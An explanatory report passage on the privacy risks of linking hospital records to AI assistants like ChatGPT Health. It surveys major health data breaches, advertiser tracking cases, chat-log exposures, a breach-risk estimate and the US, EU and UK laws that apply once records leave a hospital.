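Small breaches are far more common. The HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* records 74,299 of them in 2024, affecting fewer than five people each on average. Hackers caused only about 1%. Most of the rest involved staff doing things like looking up a relative's record out of curiosity or sending test results to the wrong patient. An AI assistant that puts a diagnosis in an email to the wrong person makes a similar mistake.

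### Contractors and the copies they hold

Contractors reported 16% of the large breaches that occurred in 2024, but those breaches accounted for 85% of the people affected. Most of the difference comes from one breach, at Change Healthcare. Without it, the contractors' share of people falls to about 29%, and their average breach affected roughly 142,000 people, compared with 68,000 for a health provider. A contractor that serves dozens of hospitals holds patient records from all of them. A 2026 breach at Aesto Health involved more than two dozen of the company's clients, according to TechRadar's *More than 9.5 million patients affected by Aesto Health breach*.

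The health department also asks organisations where the stolen data was held. Of the people affected by large breaches in 2024, 98% were in breaches reported as mainly involving network servers, and less than 0.1% in those mainly involving electronic medical record systems. These categories overlap, because organisations can choose only one main location and a record system may run on a network server. But the figures are consistent with the largest cases, in which hackers took copies of data that a company held for billing, transcription or insurance.

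One of those companies was Perry Johnson, which typed up doctors' dictated notes. In 2023 a hacker got into its systems with an employee's login. According to *Medical services company settles with 4 states over 2023 hack* (Smalley, 2026), New York's attorney general found that the company didn't require a second login step. Its software recorded the hacker's movements but didn't alert the security team, and the patient files weren't encrypted. The theft went on for two months, and the company allegedly learned of it only when the hackers got in touch. The files held data on more than 13 million people. In November 2026 the company agreed to pay four states $300,000, with another $9.7 million due if it fails to improve its security.

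Aggregators such as b.well and HealthEx are in a similar position to these contractors. HealthEx also combines a patient's records from different providers, so a thief would not have to match a psychiatrist's notes to a laboratory's results.

### Anthem and Change Healthcare

In 2015 the insurer Anthem reported that hackers had stolen data on 78.8 million people, then by far the largest US health breach. The hackers got in after an employee of a subsidiary opened a phishing email, which is designed to trick its reader into giving an attacker access. They took names, birth dates and Social Security numbers but, according to Anthem, no diagnoses or test results. Anthem later paid the US health department $16 million, still the largest penalty of its kind and about 20 cents per person affected. It also agreed to pay $115 million to settle customers' lawsuits.

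A breach of a health company can be serious even if no medical information leaks, because it can expose birth dates and Social Security numbers. People can't change their birth date the way they can replace a stolen bank card, and few ever get a new Social Security number.

Change Healthcare passes insurance claims between providers and insurers. In February 2024, hackers used stolen login details to enter a remote-access service that had no second login step, as the head of Change Healthcare's parent company, UnitedHealth, later told Congress. They copied data and then installed ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Pharmacies and clinics across the United States couldn't process claims normally for weeks. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of the response at $2.4 billion.

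UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but a second criminal group then claimed to have the data and published samples. A victim who pays cannot check that the thieves have deleted every copy. The first official estimate was that 100 million people were affected by the breach. According to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2025 Data Breach Report* (2026), the company's final notification, with a total of 192.7 million, came twenty months after the attack.

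### DentaQuest and Oracle Health

The largest breach on The HIPAA Journal's list for 2026 was at DentaQuest, which manages dental and vision insurance for about 32 million Americans. Hughes (2026), in *DentaQuest breach exposes data of 15M people, a record this year*, reports that hackers were in its systems only from 17 to 20 May. The information at risk included Social Security numbers, diagnoses, treatments and bills for more than 15 million people. Several reports blamed ShinyHunters, a criminal group.

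A larger total emerged in October for an older breach at Oracle Health, which supplies record software to hospitals, including some that patients can now connect to ChatGPT. A Texas attorney general's filing put the number of people affected at nearly 20 million (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Texas AG Says Oracle Health’s 2025 Breach Affected 20M Individuals*). Kovacs (2026), in *Oracle Health Data Breach Tally Climbs to Nearly 20 Million*, calls this far higher than the counts in earlier filings. The intruder entered the servers on 22 January 2025, and the company identified the breach in early March (Landi, 2026, *Oracle Health data breach in 2025 compromised data of 20M people*).

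The servers belonged to an old system from Cerner, which Oracle had bought. At one hospital group, Atrium Health, the breach affected only people who had received care before August 2022 in one area or before July 2021 in another. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Atrium Health Navicent Ensnared in Oracle Health Data Breach* lists diagnoses, medicines, test results and images among the exposed data. Atrium's own systems weren't affected. Patients could not have prevented the breach, and few would have known that the old copies existed.

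Patients also waited a long time to hear about it. The Beacon (2025) reported that some were only learning of the January breach in December. Oracle told hospitals that they were responsible for deciding whether the law required notices and for sending them, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Oracle Health server breach leads to hospital extortions, reports say*. Meanwhile, someone was demanding millions in cryptocurrency from the hospitals. Leaving notification to the hospitals probably also explains why Oracle Health is missing from The HIPAA Journal's list of the largest breaches, because when each hospital files its own report, one large breach appears on the portal as many smaller ones.

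If something similar happened at an aggregator, a patient might have to wait while the aggregator, the AI company and the hospital worked out who should tell them.

### Therapy notes used to blackmail patients

Vastaamo, which ran psychotherapy clinics across Finland, had left its patient database open to the internet without adequate password protection, and a hacker copied it, probably in 2018. In 2020 the hacker demanded about €450,000 in bitcoin from the company. When it didn't pay, he began publishing patients' records, including therapists' notes. He then emailed the patients, telling each that they could keep their notes private by paying €200 within a day, or €500 after that.

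About 33,000 people had records in the Vastaamo database. The company went bankrupt in 2021, and in 2024 a Finnish district court sentenced a man to six years and three months in prison for the attack. The court counted more than 20,000 attempts at blackmail but only 20 in which the victim paid. Patients lost little money overall, but thousands learned that strangers could read what they had told a therapist about their marriages, childhoods or thoughts of suicide, and no payment or conviction could make those notes private again.

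Vastaamo's breach affected far fewer people than hundreds of the breaches listed on the US portal. But the number of people affected doesn't show whether addresses or therapy notes were stolen. For someone deciding what to connect to an assistant, the type of information may matter more than the number of companies that hold it.

US hospitals hold equally sensitive data. In July 2026 an extortion group called LeakNet published screenshots that appeared to show mental health diagnoses and HIV records from NYC Health + Hospitals, New York's public hospital system. SC Media reported in *Data extortion group claims 12 million patient records stolen* (2026) that nobody had confirmed the group's figure of 12 million people. The hospital system had already acknowledged a breach affecting at least 1.8 million, and said in its *Notice of Data Breach* that the intruder appeared to have got in through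 a breach at an outside vendor. The stolen data included biometric information, which people can't replace like a password. Patients who use an aggregator's identity check may now give biometric data to another company before they see any test results.

### Reused passwords at 23andMe

In 2023 an attacker got into about 14,000 accounts at 23andMe, a company that sells DNA tests, by trying passwords stolen from other websites. The passwords worked because customers had reused them and the company didn't require a second login step.

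The attacker then used a feature that shows customers their genetic relatives. Each account gave access to some details of hundreds of other people, so the attacker obtained information on about 6.9 million people through 14,000 accounts. The attacker offered lists for sale that singled out people of Ashkenazi Jewish and Chinese ancestry. 23andMe began requiring a second login step and agreed to pay $30 million to settle US lawsuits. Britain's data protection regulator fined the company £2.31 million.

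A strong password would not have protected most of those 6.9 million people, because their data was exposed through distant relatives' accounts. Connected medical records don't link patients to strangers in this way, though a record can contain a family history. The more direct risk is to the ChatGPT account itself. If someone reuses an old password for it, that password gives access to records from every hospital they connect, even if each hospital's portal has its own strong password.

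### Health data sent to advertisers

Companies can also use health data in ways the user never expected, without any break-in. Many apps and websites contain code that reports what visitors do to advertising companies. If a visitor books an appointment or searches for a drug, the code can send that fact to the advertising company, along with an identifier for the visitor's device.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against three health companies over this kind of sharing. All three settled without admitting wrongdoing.

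| Company | What the FTC alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flo, a period-tracking app | Told Facebook, Google and others about events such as a pregnancy, after promising to keep health data private | Settlement in 2021 with no fine |
| GoodRx, a drug discount service | Sent details of users' medicines and conditions to Facebook, Google and others | $1.5 million penalty in 2023 |
| BetterHelp, an online therapy service | Used clients' email addresses and questionnaire answers for advertising on Facebook, Snapchat and elsewhere | $7.8 million for customers in 2023 |

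According to the FTC, GoodRx made lists of people who had bought particular medicines, such as those for heart disease, and uploaded their contact details to Facebook. Facebook matched the details to user profiles so that GoodRx could show those people health-related advertisements. BetterHelp used the fact that someone had been in therapy to help Facebook find similar people. An email address alone reveals medical information when it appears on a list of people who have sought therapy.

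Flo users also sued. Google agreed to pay $48 million and Flo $8 million, while Meta, Facebook's parent company, went to trial. In August 2025 a California jury found that Meta had violated state privacy law by collecting the app's data. The settlements were much larger than the FTC's penalties, but they came years after Flo shared the data. Users had learned of the sharing only through a newspaper investigation in 2019.

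Hospitals have had the same problem. According to the HIPAA Journal, tracking code on hospital websites, and even in patient portals, often sends data to outside companies. This can count as a breach if there is no proper contract. In 2024 the insurer Kaiser reported such a breach affecting 13.4 million people, one of the ten largest on the federal breach portal.

These cases are a reason to read an AI company's advertising terms closely, including the promise that OpenAI narrowed in November. But even a firm promise may not be enough, because Flo and BetterHelp explicitly promised privacy and their users still couldn't see what the software was sending.

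### The sale of 23andMe

In March 2025, 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. Its most valuable asset was the genetic data of about 15 million customers, and any sale needed the court's approval. More than two dozen states went to court to argue that the company couldn't sell genetic data without each customer's consent. About 1.9 million customers asked the company to delete their data.

The drug company Regeneron initially won the bidding with an offer of $256 million. A non-profit led by Anne Wojcicki, one of 23andMe's founders, then offered $305 million, and the sale went through in July. The new owner promised to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data, so the outcome was much better than many people had feared. But customers had no say in who the buyer was, and those who disliked the choice could only delete their data, if they heard about the sale in time.

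A connected record could pass to a new owner in the same way. Patients choose an assistant partly because they trust its maker, but an aggregator that another company could buy may also hold their records. If a patient disconnects without asking for deletion, a copy could remain and pass to the next owner.

### Chats that AI companies exposed

AI companies have exposed some users' conversations, usually through faults or confusing design. In March 2023, a bug let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's chats. It also revealed some payment details of about 1.2% of paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

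In the summer of 2025, journalists at Fast Company found thousands of shared ChatGPT conversations through Google, including some about mental health and personal relationships. Users who created a link to share a conversation could tick a box that let search engines find it, and many evidently ticked it without understanding what it did. OpenAI removed the option within a day or so and worked to get the pages out of search results. Weeks later, Forbes reported that Google had indexed more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, xAI's chatbot, whose share button had published them without a clear warning.

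In November 2025 OpenAI disclosed that a hacker had breached Mixpanel, a contractor that analysed how people used OpenAI's website for software developers. The hacker took names and email addresses but no conversations. OpenAI's own security could not have stopped the breach, just as Atrium's could not have stopped the one at Oracle Health.

None of these incidents involved connected medical records, but a chat shared by mistake could now include an answer that quotes one.

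### What happens to the people affected

The breach portal counts people whose data an outsider may have seen. It doesn't record what happened to those people afterwards, and no other US source tracks this systematically.

Fraud is the harm people have tried hardest to measure. A thief with someone's insurance details can get treatment or drugs in that person's name, and the victim may later find a stranger's blood type or diagnosis in their record. In a 2015 survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research company, 65% of victims of medical identity theft said they had paid to resolve it, spending $13,500 on average. The survey had industry sponsors and is more than ten years old. It also studied people who already knew they were victims, so it can't show what share of breaches lead to fraud.

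Extortion is easier to trace to a particular breach, because the criminal usually mentions the stolen data. Vastaamo is the best-documented case of criminals extorting patients directly. In the US, criminals have more often extorted the organisation, as they did with Oracle Health's hospitals. Patients then suffer mainly if the organisation refuses to pay, or if the thieves publish the data anyway.

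Distress and embarrassment rarely appear in official figures. They may also affect health, if people who no longer trust their doctor's confidentiality hold back information or avoid care. In a US survey that Agaku and colleagues analysed in 2014, 12% of adults said they had withheld information from a health provider because of privacy or security concerns. The survey asked about general worries, so it doesn't show that any breach caused them. But it suggests that if people lost confidence in how assistants handle their records, some would tell their doctors less, making those records less useful.

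The best evidence of physical harm comes from hospitals that lost the use of their computers. In *Trends in Ransomware Attacks on US Hospitals*, Neprash, McGlave and colleagues (2022) counted 374 ransomware attacks on care providers between 2016 and 2021, and warned that the disruption might threaten patients' safety. Some of the same researchers later estimated that such attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients over those years. A breach at an AI company wouldn't stop a hospital from working, so this evidence doesn't apply to assistants.

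All these harms are hard to measure. Someone whose Social Security number leaked from four companies can't tell which leak led to a fraudulent loan. Stolen data may go unused for years. Breach notices can also be too vague to help. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *2026 Midyear Data Breach Report* (2026) found that the cause was undisclosed in 34% of breaches across all industries in the first half of 2026. Jiang and colleagues think the portal probably undercounts breaches. We can be fairly sure that most people in a large breach never notice any consequence, since a billion cases of serious harm would be obvious, but we can't say what share do notice one.

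### An illustrative estimate for several copies

Simple arithmetic can show how extra copies add to the risk. Suppose that each organisation holding Ruth's record has a 2% chance of a breach in any year, a figure chosen for illustration, and that breaches at different organisations are independent.

With one holder, the chance of a year without a breach is 98%. The chance of five years without one is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so the chance of at least one breach is about 10%. If Ruth's practice, b.well and OpenAI each hold a copy for five years, there are fifteen yearly risks instead of five, and the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98¹⁵, or about 26%. The next table gives the same calculation for other yearly risks.

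| Yearly chance of a breach at each holder | One holder, five years | Three holders, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 14% |
| 2% | 10% | 26% |
| 4% | 18% | 46% |

The portal allows a very rough check on the assumption. Health providers reported 605 large breaches in 2025. If each had hit a different one of the roughly 52,000 provider organisations that HealthEx can reach, about 1.2% of them would have had a breach that year. The true number of US providers is larger, which would lower the rate. But big hospitals are more attractive targets than small practices, and the breach count leaves out those that contractors reported.

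A breach at a company also may not expose every patient. If each breach exposed half of the company's patients, Ruth's risk would be half as large, and the first row of the table would apply.

The least realistic assumption is that breaches are independent. In 2023 criminals exploited a flaw in MOVEit, a program for transferring files, and stole data from many organisations that had no other connection. The Maryland Health Care Commission's *Health Care Data Breaches* (2025) attributes more than half of all exposed records to three sources: Anthem, Change Healthcare, and MOVEit and other third-party breaches in 2023. If Ruth's three holders all used the same vulnerable software, they might suffer a breach together. For a given yearly risk, the chance of at least one breach would then be somewhat lower than 26%, but several copies would be more likely to leak at once.

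The calculation also assumes that a leak of any copy would be equally harmful. Ruth's practice has her full notes, while b.well may hold her record only briefly. OpenAI may have all of that plus her own questions, which could be more revealing than the record. A first leak of her conversations about depression could do much more damage than a second leak of the same cholesterol result. The estimate covers only breaches at the companies, so it leaves out stolen passwords, misdirected emails and the sale of data.

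### AI companies' defences and AI-assisted attacks

It isn't clear whether an AI company is more or less likely than a hospital to suffer a breach. Hospitals have a poor record. Jiang and colleagues point to hospitals' limited cybersecurity resources, and the health department found that many organisations added a second login step only after hackers had used a stolen password. A large AI company can afford far more security staff than a family practice, and OpenAI encrypts connected health data separately.

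But the AI company is also a much bigger target. So many people ask ChatGPT about their health that one successful attack could expose more of them than any hospital breach. AI companies also change their products quickly, and a new feature can expose data without an attack, as happened with shared chats in 2025. There are no comparable statistics for AI companies, because the portal covers health organisations and their contractors, and a company that offers a consumer assistant is usually neither.

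Ruth's practice keeps its copy of her record, so connecting the record to OpenAI adds OpenAI's risk to the practice's. Excellent security at OpenAI would make the increase small, but the total risk would fall only if an existing holder deleted its copy.

Past breach rates may also be a poor guide to the next few years. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). Many of those attacks probably involved AI. The US figures in The HIPAA Journal's latest update stop in late August, so they can't yet show whether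 health organisations have seen a similar rise. If the yearly risk of a breach at each holder doubled from 2% to 4%, the five-year estimate for Ruth's three copies would rise from 26% to 46%.

The British agency also said that the new attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. Change Healthcare and Perry Johnson both lacked a second login step, one of the most basic precautions. Ruth can turn that on for her own ChatGPT account, but she has no practical way to check whether every company with a copy of her record requires it of its staff.

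## Which laws apply once a record leaves the hospital

US health privacy law depends mostly on who holds the information, so a record can lose its strongest legal protection when a patient copies it to an app. For example, a family practice and OpenAI can hold the same cholesterol result under different laws.

### Whom HIPAA binds

HIPAA applies to health providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims between them, and contractors that handle patient data for any of these. For example, HIPAA protects a list of prescriptions at the pharmacy, but not the same list in an app that the patient used to find a discount, according to the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard.

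This boundary reflects the law's origins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The HIPAA Privacy Rule* (2026), Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 to make health insurance easier to get and keep, and to reduce fraud and administrative costs. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first privacy rule in December 2000, long before patients could link their hospital records to phone apps.

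HIPAA also gives patients a right to copies of most of their record, though not of psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separately. A patient can have the copy sent to an app. According to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *OCR Issues Five New HIPAA FAQs on Health Information Apps* (2019), the provider generally has to send it even if it doubts the app's security or dislikes what the app may do with the data. Once a patient has had information sent to an app that HIPAA doesn't cover, HIPAA no longer protects the app's copy, according to HHS's *FAQs* (2019). HIPAA still protects the provider's copy.

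After a 2020 court ruling, it mattered whether an app counted as the patient or as a third party. According to HHS's *Important Notice Regarding Individuals’ Right of Access to Health Records*, the court ruled that patients' right to have records sent to a third party covers only copies of an electronic health record. It also ruled that HIPAA's cap on fees applies when patients request copies for themselves, but not when they have them sent to a third party.

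A HIPAA rule that HHS published in November 2026 treats getting records through a personal health app as part of the patient's own right of access. Kristen Valdes, the founder of b.well, calls this a "first party request" in Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) and expects it to reduce the work of assembling a record. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that transfers to these apps will be free and that providers will have 15 days instead of 30 to answer a request, with one possible extension. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, and providers then have 180 days to comply.

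The rule will speed up transfers but will not extend HIPAA to the recipient. It defines a personal health app as one not managed by a HIPAA-covered organisation or contractor.

### The rule against withholding records

A right to a copy isn't much use if the hospital sends it on paper. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 therefore prohibits "information blocking", which means unreasonably interfering with access to electronic health information. Federal rules from 2020 require certified record software to have a standard FHIR interface for patients' apps. According to Paubox, the Cures Act is the legal basis for b.well to collect records for ChatGPT.

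There are exceptions. A hospital can refuse a connection that would endanger its systems, for example, but not just because it dislikes AI companies. It may also warn patients about an app's privacy practices, as long as the warning is accurate and doesn't unfairly single out one app. Software developers and record networks can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, while hospitals and doctors can lose some Medicare payments.

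EPIC's *New Rule Promotes Patient Access But Raises Privacy Concern* (2020) warned that records would lose HIPAA's protection when patients moved them to consumer apps. It also quoted the head of the American Medical Association, who said the practice could make patients less willing to use technology. Without the rule, though, hospitals and software companies could have cited privacy as a reason to keep patients from their own records.

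### The contract OpenAI doesn't offer

HIPAA can apply to an AI company that works for a hospital. The hospital must first sign a business associate agreement, which limits what the company may do with patient data. The company must safeguard the data, report breaches to the hospital and hold its subcontractors to the same terms. When the work ends, it must return or destroy the data if feasible. HHS can also penalise the company directly.

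OpenAI offers no such agreement for Health in ChatGPT, which it says isn't meant for use by hospitals or other HIPAA-covered organisations. It sells them separate products, ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians, that support HIPAA compliance. The same cholesterol result could therefore reach OpenAI in two ways, with different legal consequences:

| Who has Ruth's result | Whom they are working for | Does HIPAA apply? |
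|---|---|---|
| Her family practice | Ruth, as her health provider | Yes |
| OpenAI, through a clinical product covered by an agreement | The practice | Yes |
| b.well, collecting records for ChatGPT | OpenAI | Generally not |
| OpenAI, through Health in ChatGPT | Ruth, as a consumer | No |

Ruth can't get HIPAA protection by asking OpenAI for an agreement, because such agreements are made between health organisations and their vendors. Companies that retrieve records for patients through TEFCA, the national network, accept some duties similar to HIPAA's by contract, but those duties don't bring OpenAI's copy under HIPAA.

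### What the Federal Trade Commission can enforce

Where HIPAA doesn't apply, OpenAI's privacy promises still have legal force because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. If a company promises not to share health data and then shares it, the FTC can treat the promise as deception, as it did with Flo, GoodRx and BetterHelp. This enforcement has continued under the current commission. In July 2026, the FTC and several states took action against the telehealth company Hims & Hers over privacy practices they considered deceptive and unlawful.

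The Health Breach Notification Rule requires companies outside HIPAA that offer personal health records to notify users of a breach, even if they never promised to. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission On Breaches by Health Apps* (2021) interpreted the rule as covering apps that can draw health information from several sources. It also counted sharing data without the user's authorisation as a breach, even if no hacker is involved. The FTC wrote both points into the rule in 2024.

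ChatGPT's health feature seems to fit the definition, since it can combine hospital records with Apple Health data for the user's own benefit. If thieves took those records, OpenAI would have to tell affected users without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. If the breach affected at least 500 people, it would have to notify the FTC at the same time. A contractor such as b.well would have to report a breach of its own systems to OpenAI, which would then tell users. This partly settles who warns the patient, but a similar chain worked badly in the Oracle Health case.

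The FTC has since withdrawn its 2021 statement. Its *Rescission of Policy Statement* explains that the 2024 rule superseded the statement, so the withdrawal didn't remove the rule's duties.

### Whether enforcing promises is enough

A company can change its promises, as Sara Geoghegan of EPIC warned before OpenAI did so in November. It can also avoid deception by promising very little, and someone who needs cheap medical advice may accept weak terms because the alternative is no advice.

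Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the FTC has also usually been unable to obtain a fine or refunds through the courts for a company's first deceptive practice. GoodRx paid a penalty and Flo did not, because the FTC also accused GoodRx of violating the breach notification rule. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, and they are unlikely to notice when a company breaks a promise about what happens on its servers.

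The case for enforcing promises is stronger than these examples suggest, because a company can promise stricter protections than HIPAA requires. HIPAA lets a hospital remove identifying details from patient records and sell them without asking permission, whereas OpenAI has promised not to train its models on synced records at all. The FTC can also enforce a specific promise about a product that legislators did not anticipate. Its settlements typically last 20 years, and a company that violates one can face large penalties.

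A company is also not completely free to change its privacy promises. In 2004 the FTC brought a case against Gateway Learning, which sold reading products, for applying a weaker privacy policy to information it had collected under a stronger one. In 2024 FTC staff warned AI companies that quietly changing their terms in this way could be unfair or deceptive. The FTC could therefore argue that OpenAI had acted unfairly or deceptively if it trained on conversations from the summer under its November terms.

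A company's promises are a reasonable basis for punishing it if it lies, but they are a poor way to set minimum protections, because users need those protections most when a company has made no useful promise or has openly changed its terms.

### What state laws add

Washington State's My Health My Data Act, most of which took effect in March 2024, requires a company to get consent before collecting or using someone's health data, unless it needs the data to provide a service the person requested. Sharing the data generally requires separate consent, and selling it requires a signed authorisation. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

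The act defines collecting data broadly enough to include processing it, so a Washington resident could argue that OpenAI needs her specific consent to train a model on a conversation about her blood test. A training setting that was on by default might not count as that consent. OpenAI could reply that training is part of the service or that it had removed identifying details. The outcome would depend on how OpenAI handled the data.

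Washington residents can also require a company to delete their health data, including copies in archives and backups, and to pass the request on to contractors and others that received the data. This would protect Ruth much better than disconnecting her practice and hoping that b.well kept nothing. Residents can sue under the state's consumer protection law. Nevada has a similar act, but only the state can enforce it.

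California's medical confidentiality law may treat some health apps as health providers, because it covers businesses that offer software designed to store medical information so that people can manage it. That wording seems to fit ChatGPT's Health tab better than an ordinary chat.

New York's legislature passed its own Health Information Privacy Act in 2026, after Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed an earlier version. The ACLU's *Protect New Yorkers' Private Health Information* urges her to sign the new one. As of mid-September, she had not decided. Until Congress acts, people using the same assistant can have different legal protections depending on which state they live in.

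### The Health Information Privacy Reform Act

A Senate bill, S. 3097, would give this kind of data federal protection. Senator Bill Cassidy, who chairs the Senate health committee, introduced it on 4 November 2025, as described in Inside Privacy's *U.S. Senate Introduces the Health Information Privacy Reform Act*. The committee approved a heavily revised version by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026.

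*HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), by the US law firm Alston & Bird, lists the main changes. Companies outside HIPAA could collect, use and keep health information only as far as reasonably necessary, with exceptions for purposes such as research and fraud prevention. They would need written authorisation, which people could later revoke, to sell or transfer the information or use it for marketing.

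The bill would also require HHS to write binding rules within 18 months on how much health data companies may use to train and run AI models. Much would depend on whether those rules restrict training on health conversations or define the data necessary for a model broadly.

The original bill, as summarised in the Senate HELP Committee's *S. 3097, Health Information Privacy Reform Act*, required a company receiving records through a patient's right of access to tell the patient that HIPAA would no longer protect the records. According to Alston & Bird, the committee's revised bill omits this requirement, so patients may still have to find out for themselves about the most important legal effect of connecting a record.

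A Senate committee formally reported the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* on 4 August, which made it eligible for a vote of the full Senate (U.S. Senate, 2026). The House would also have to pass it. If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters would have to reintroduce it.

Two other bills deal with parts of the problem. *US Lawmakers Seek Ban on Selling AI Chatbot Health Data* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a June proposal to stop companies from selling health and location data that people enter into AI systems. Around the start of October, the Senate passed a separate Cassidy bill. *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare* (Greig, 2026) reports that it would make health organisations adopt minimum security standards, such as a second login step. The bill focuses on the health sector,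 so it might protect the hospital's copy of a record better than an AI company's.

### When a court demands the conversations

Privacy laws usually make an exception for court orders, and a company's promise to delete data can't override one. These orders can affect people who have nothing to do with a case, as happened in OpenAI's copyright dispute with The New York Times and other publishers.

On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted. Publishers suing OpenAI thought the logs might show ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order covered even chats that users had deleted themselves, though it excluded some business and education customers. OpenAI objected that the order violated users' privacy, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld it in June.

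OpenAI's obligation to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the parties reached an agreement, but it still had to keep what it had already saved. In November Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Judge Stein upheld that decision in January 2026. According to Axios, the logs the publishers obtained included temporary chats that OpenAI was supposed to delete after 30 days.

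The order predates connected records, so it isn't evidence that anyone obtained synced hospital data. But a similar order could delay the deletion of a chat that includes a diagnosis. Removing names does less to hide someone's identity when a conversation mentions a rare disease, a small town and the date of an operation.

### No privilege for a chatbot

Most US states have a doctor-patient privilege, which lets patients keep certain communications with their doctors out of court, though it has many exceptions. Federal courts generally don't recognise it, although since 1996 they have protected confidential conversations with psychotherapists. A conversation with ChatGPT has neither protection, because ChatGPT is not a licensed doctor or therapist.

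Courts have begun to apply similar reasoning to legal advice. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), Judge Jed Rakoff decided that attorney-client privilege didn't protect documents a fraud defendant had made with Claude, because Claude wasn't a lawyer and Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose user data to the authorities. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for some form of legal privilege for sensitive conversations with AI.

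Suppose Ruth injures her back in a car accident and sues the other driver for compensation. Because of that claim, she would probably have to disclose the relevant medical records anyway. The other driver's lawyer could also ask for her ChatGPT conversations, in which she may have speculated that the pain began before the accident, even if her doctor's notes don't suggest this. The extra legal exposure therefore comes more from what she writes about the record than from the copy itself.

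Under the Stored Communications Act of 1986, police generally need a warrant to make an online service hand over the content of private messages, but courts have had little opportunity to decide how the law applies to chatbots. In January, Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology asked whether OpenAI would tell users about requests for their health data.

Private messages can become evidence about reproductive health. In 2022, Nebraska police obtained a warrant for Facebook messages between a mother and her 17-year-old daughter about abortion pills. The mother later pleaded guilty to charges that included providing an illegal abortion, and a judge sentenced her to two years in prison. The case didn't involve an AI assistant, but someone could ask ChatGPT the same questions.

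Investigators can also obtain hospital records, because HIPAA allows providers to comply with court orders and some other legal demands. A 2024 rule limited disclosures about lawful reproductive care, but according to the HIPAA Guide's *New HIPAA Regulations 2026*, a Texas judge struck it down in June 2025 and HHS chose not to appeal. S. 3097 would stop companies from selling or voluntarily transferring health information to governments, but they would still have to obey warrants and subpoenas.

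The best-documented immigration case also involves records that people never gave to an assistant. In 2025 US health officials gave immigration authorities data on people enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for those with low incomes. Several states sued, and in December a federal judge in California allowed immigration authorities to use basic details from those states, such as addresses, but continued to block more sensitive health information. Keeping their records from an assistant wouldn't have protected anyone, because the government already had the data.

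### The European Union and the United Kingdom

In the EU and the UK, a record keeps its main legal protection when it reaches an app, because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both hospitals and AI companies. The UK has had its own similar version since leaving the EU. Both versions treat health data as a special category that an organisation may use only on specific grounds, such as medical care under a duty of confidentiality or the person's explicit consent.

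For a consumer assistant, the obvious legal ground for using health records is explicit consent. The company must explain each purpose it will use the data for, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. People can ask for a copy of their data and, in many cases, have it erased. The company would probably also have to assess the risks before launching the feature. Fines for serious violations can reach 4% of worldwide annual revenue in either jurisdiction.

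Some of OpenAI's US choices would be harder to defend in the EU. Someone who agreed to let ChatGPT explain a blood test hasn't explicitly agreed to let OpenAI train a model on the conversation, and a general setting that was on by default wouldn't normally count as consent. The protection can also cover facts a company infers. In 2022 the EU's highest court held that data which indirectly reveals something sensitive can belong to the special category, so a restaurant suggestion that reveals a diagnosis might qualify.

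According to Axios, OpenAI excluded these countries from the January launch because local rules require additional compliance work. There may also be a technical reason, since b.well's network connects to US providers. People there avoid the new risks but miss the benefits, and they can still paste a hospital letter into an ordinary chat.

The main difference under European law is that patients have legal rights against whichever company holds their records, whatever its terms promise. The law doesn't guarantee good security or quick enforcement. The GDPR covered Vastaamo's patients when a hacker published their therapy notes.

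### When an assistant could count as a medical device

Privacy law doesn't require medical advice to be correct. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. OpenAI's statement that its health feature isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment is a warning to users, but it also supports the legal position that the feature isn't a medical device.

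A disclaimer alone doesn't determine whether a product is a medical device, because the FDA can also consider how the company designs and promotes it. In Fidji Simo's story about ChatGPT catching a dangerous prescription, ChatGPT does something close to medical decision support. Telling that story once at a press event probably wouldn't make ChatGPT a medical device, but an advertising campaign promising to catch such errors might.

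The FDA revised two guidance documents on 6 January 2026, the day before OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health. One covers general wellness products, such as software that encourages exercise or better sleep without claiming to treat a disease. The other covers decision support for health professionals, which can be exempt from device regulation if the professional can check the reasons for a recommendation. That exemption doesn't apply to advice for patients, who usually can't check the reasons as a professional can. Under a separate policy, the FDA chooses not to regulate many low-risk apps that help patients organise their health information.

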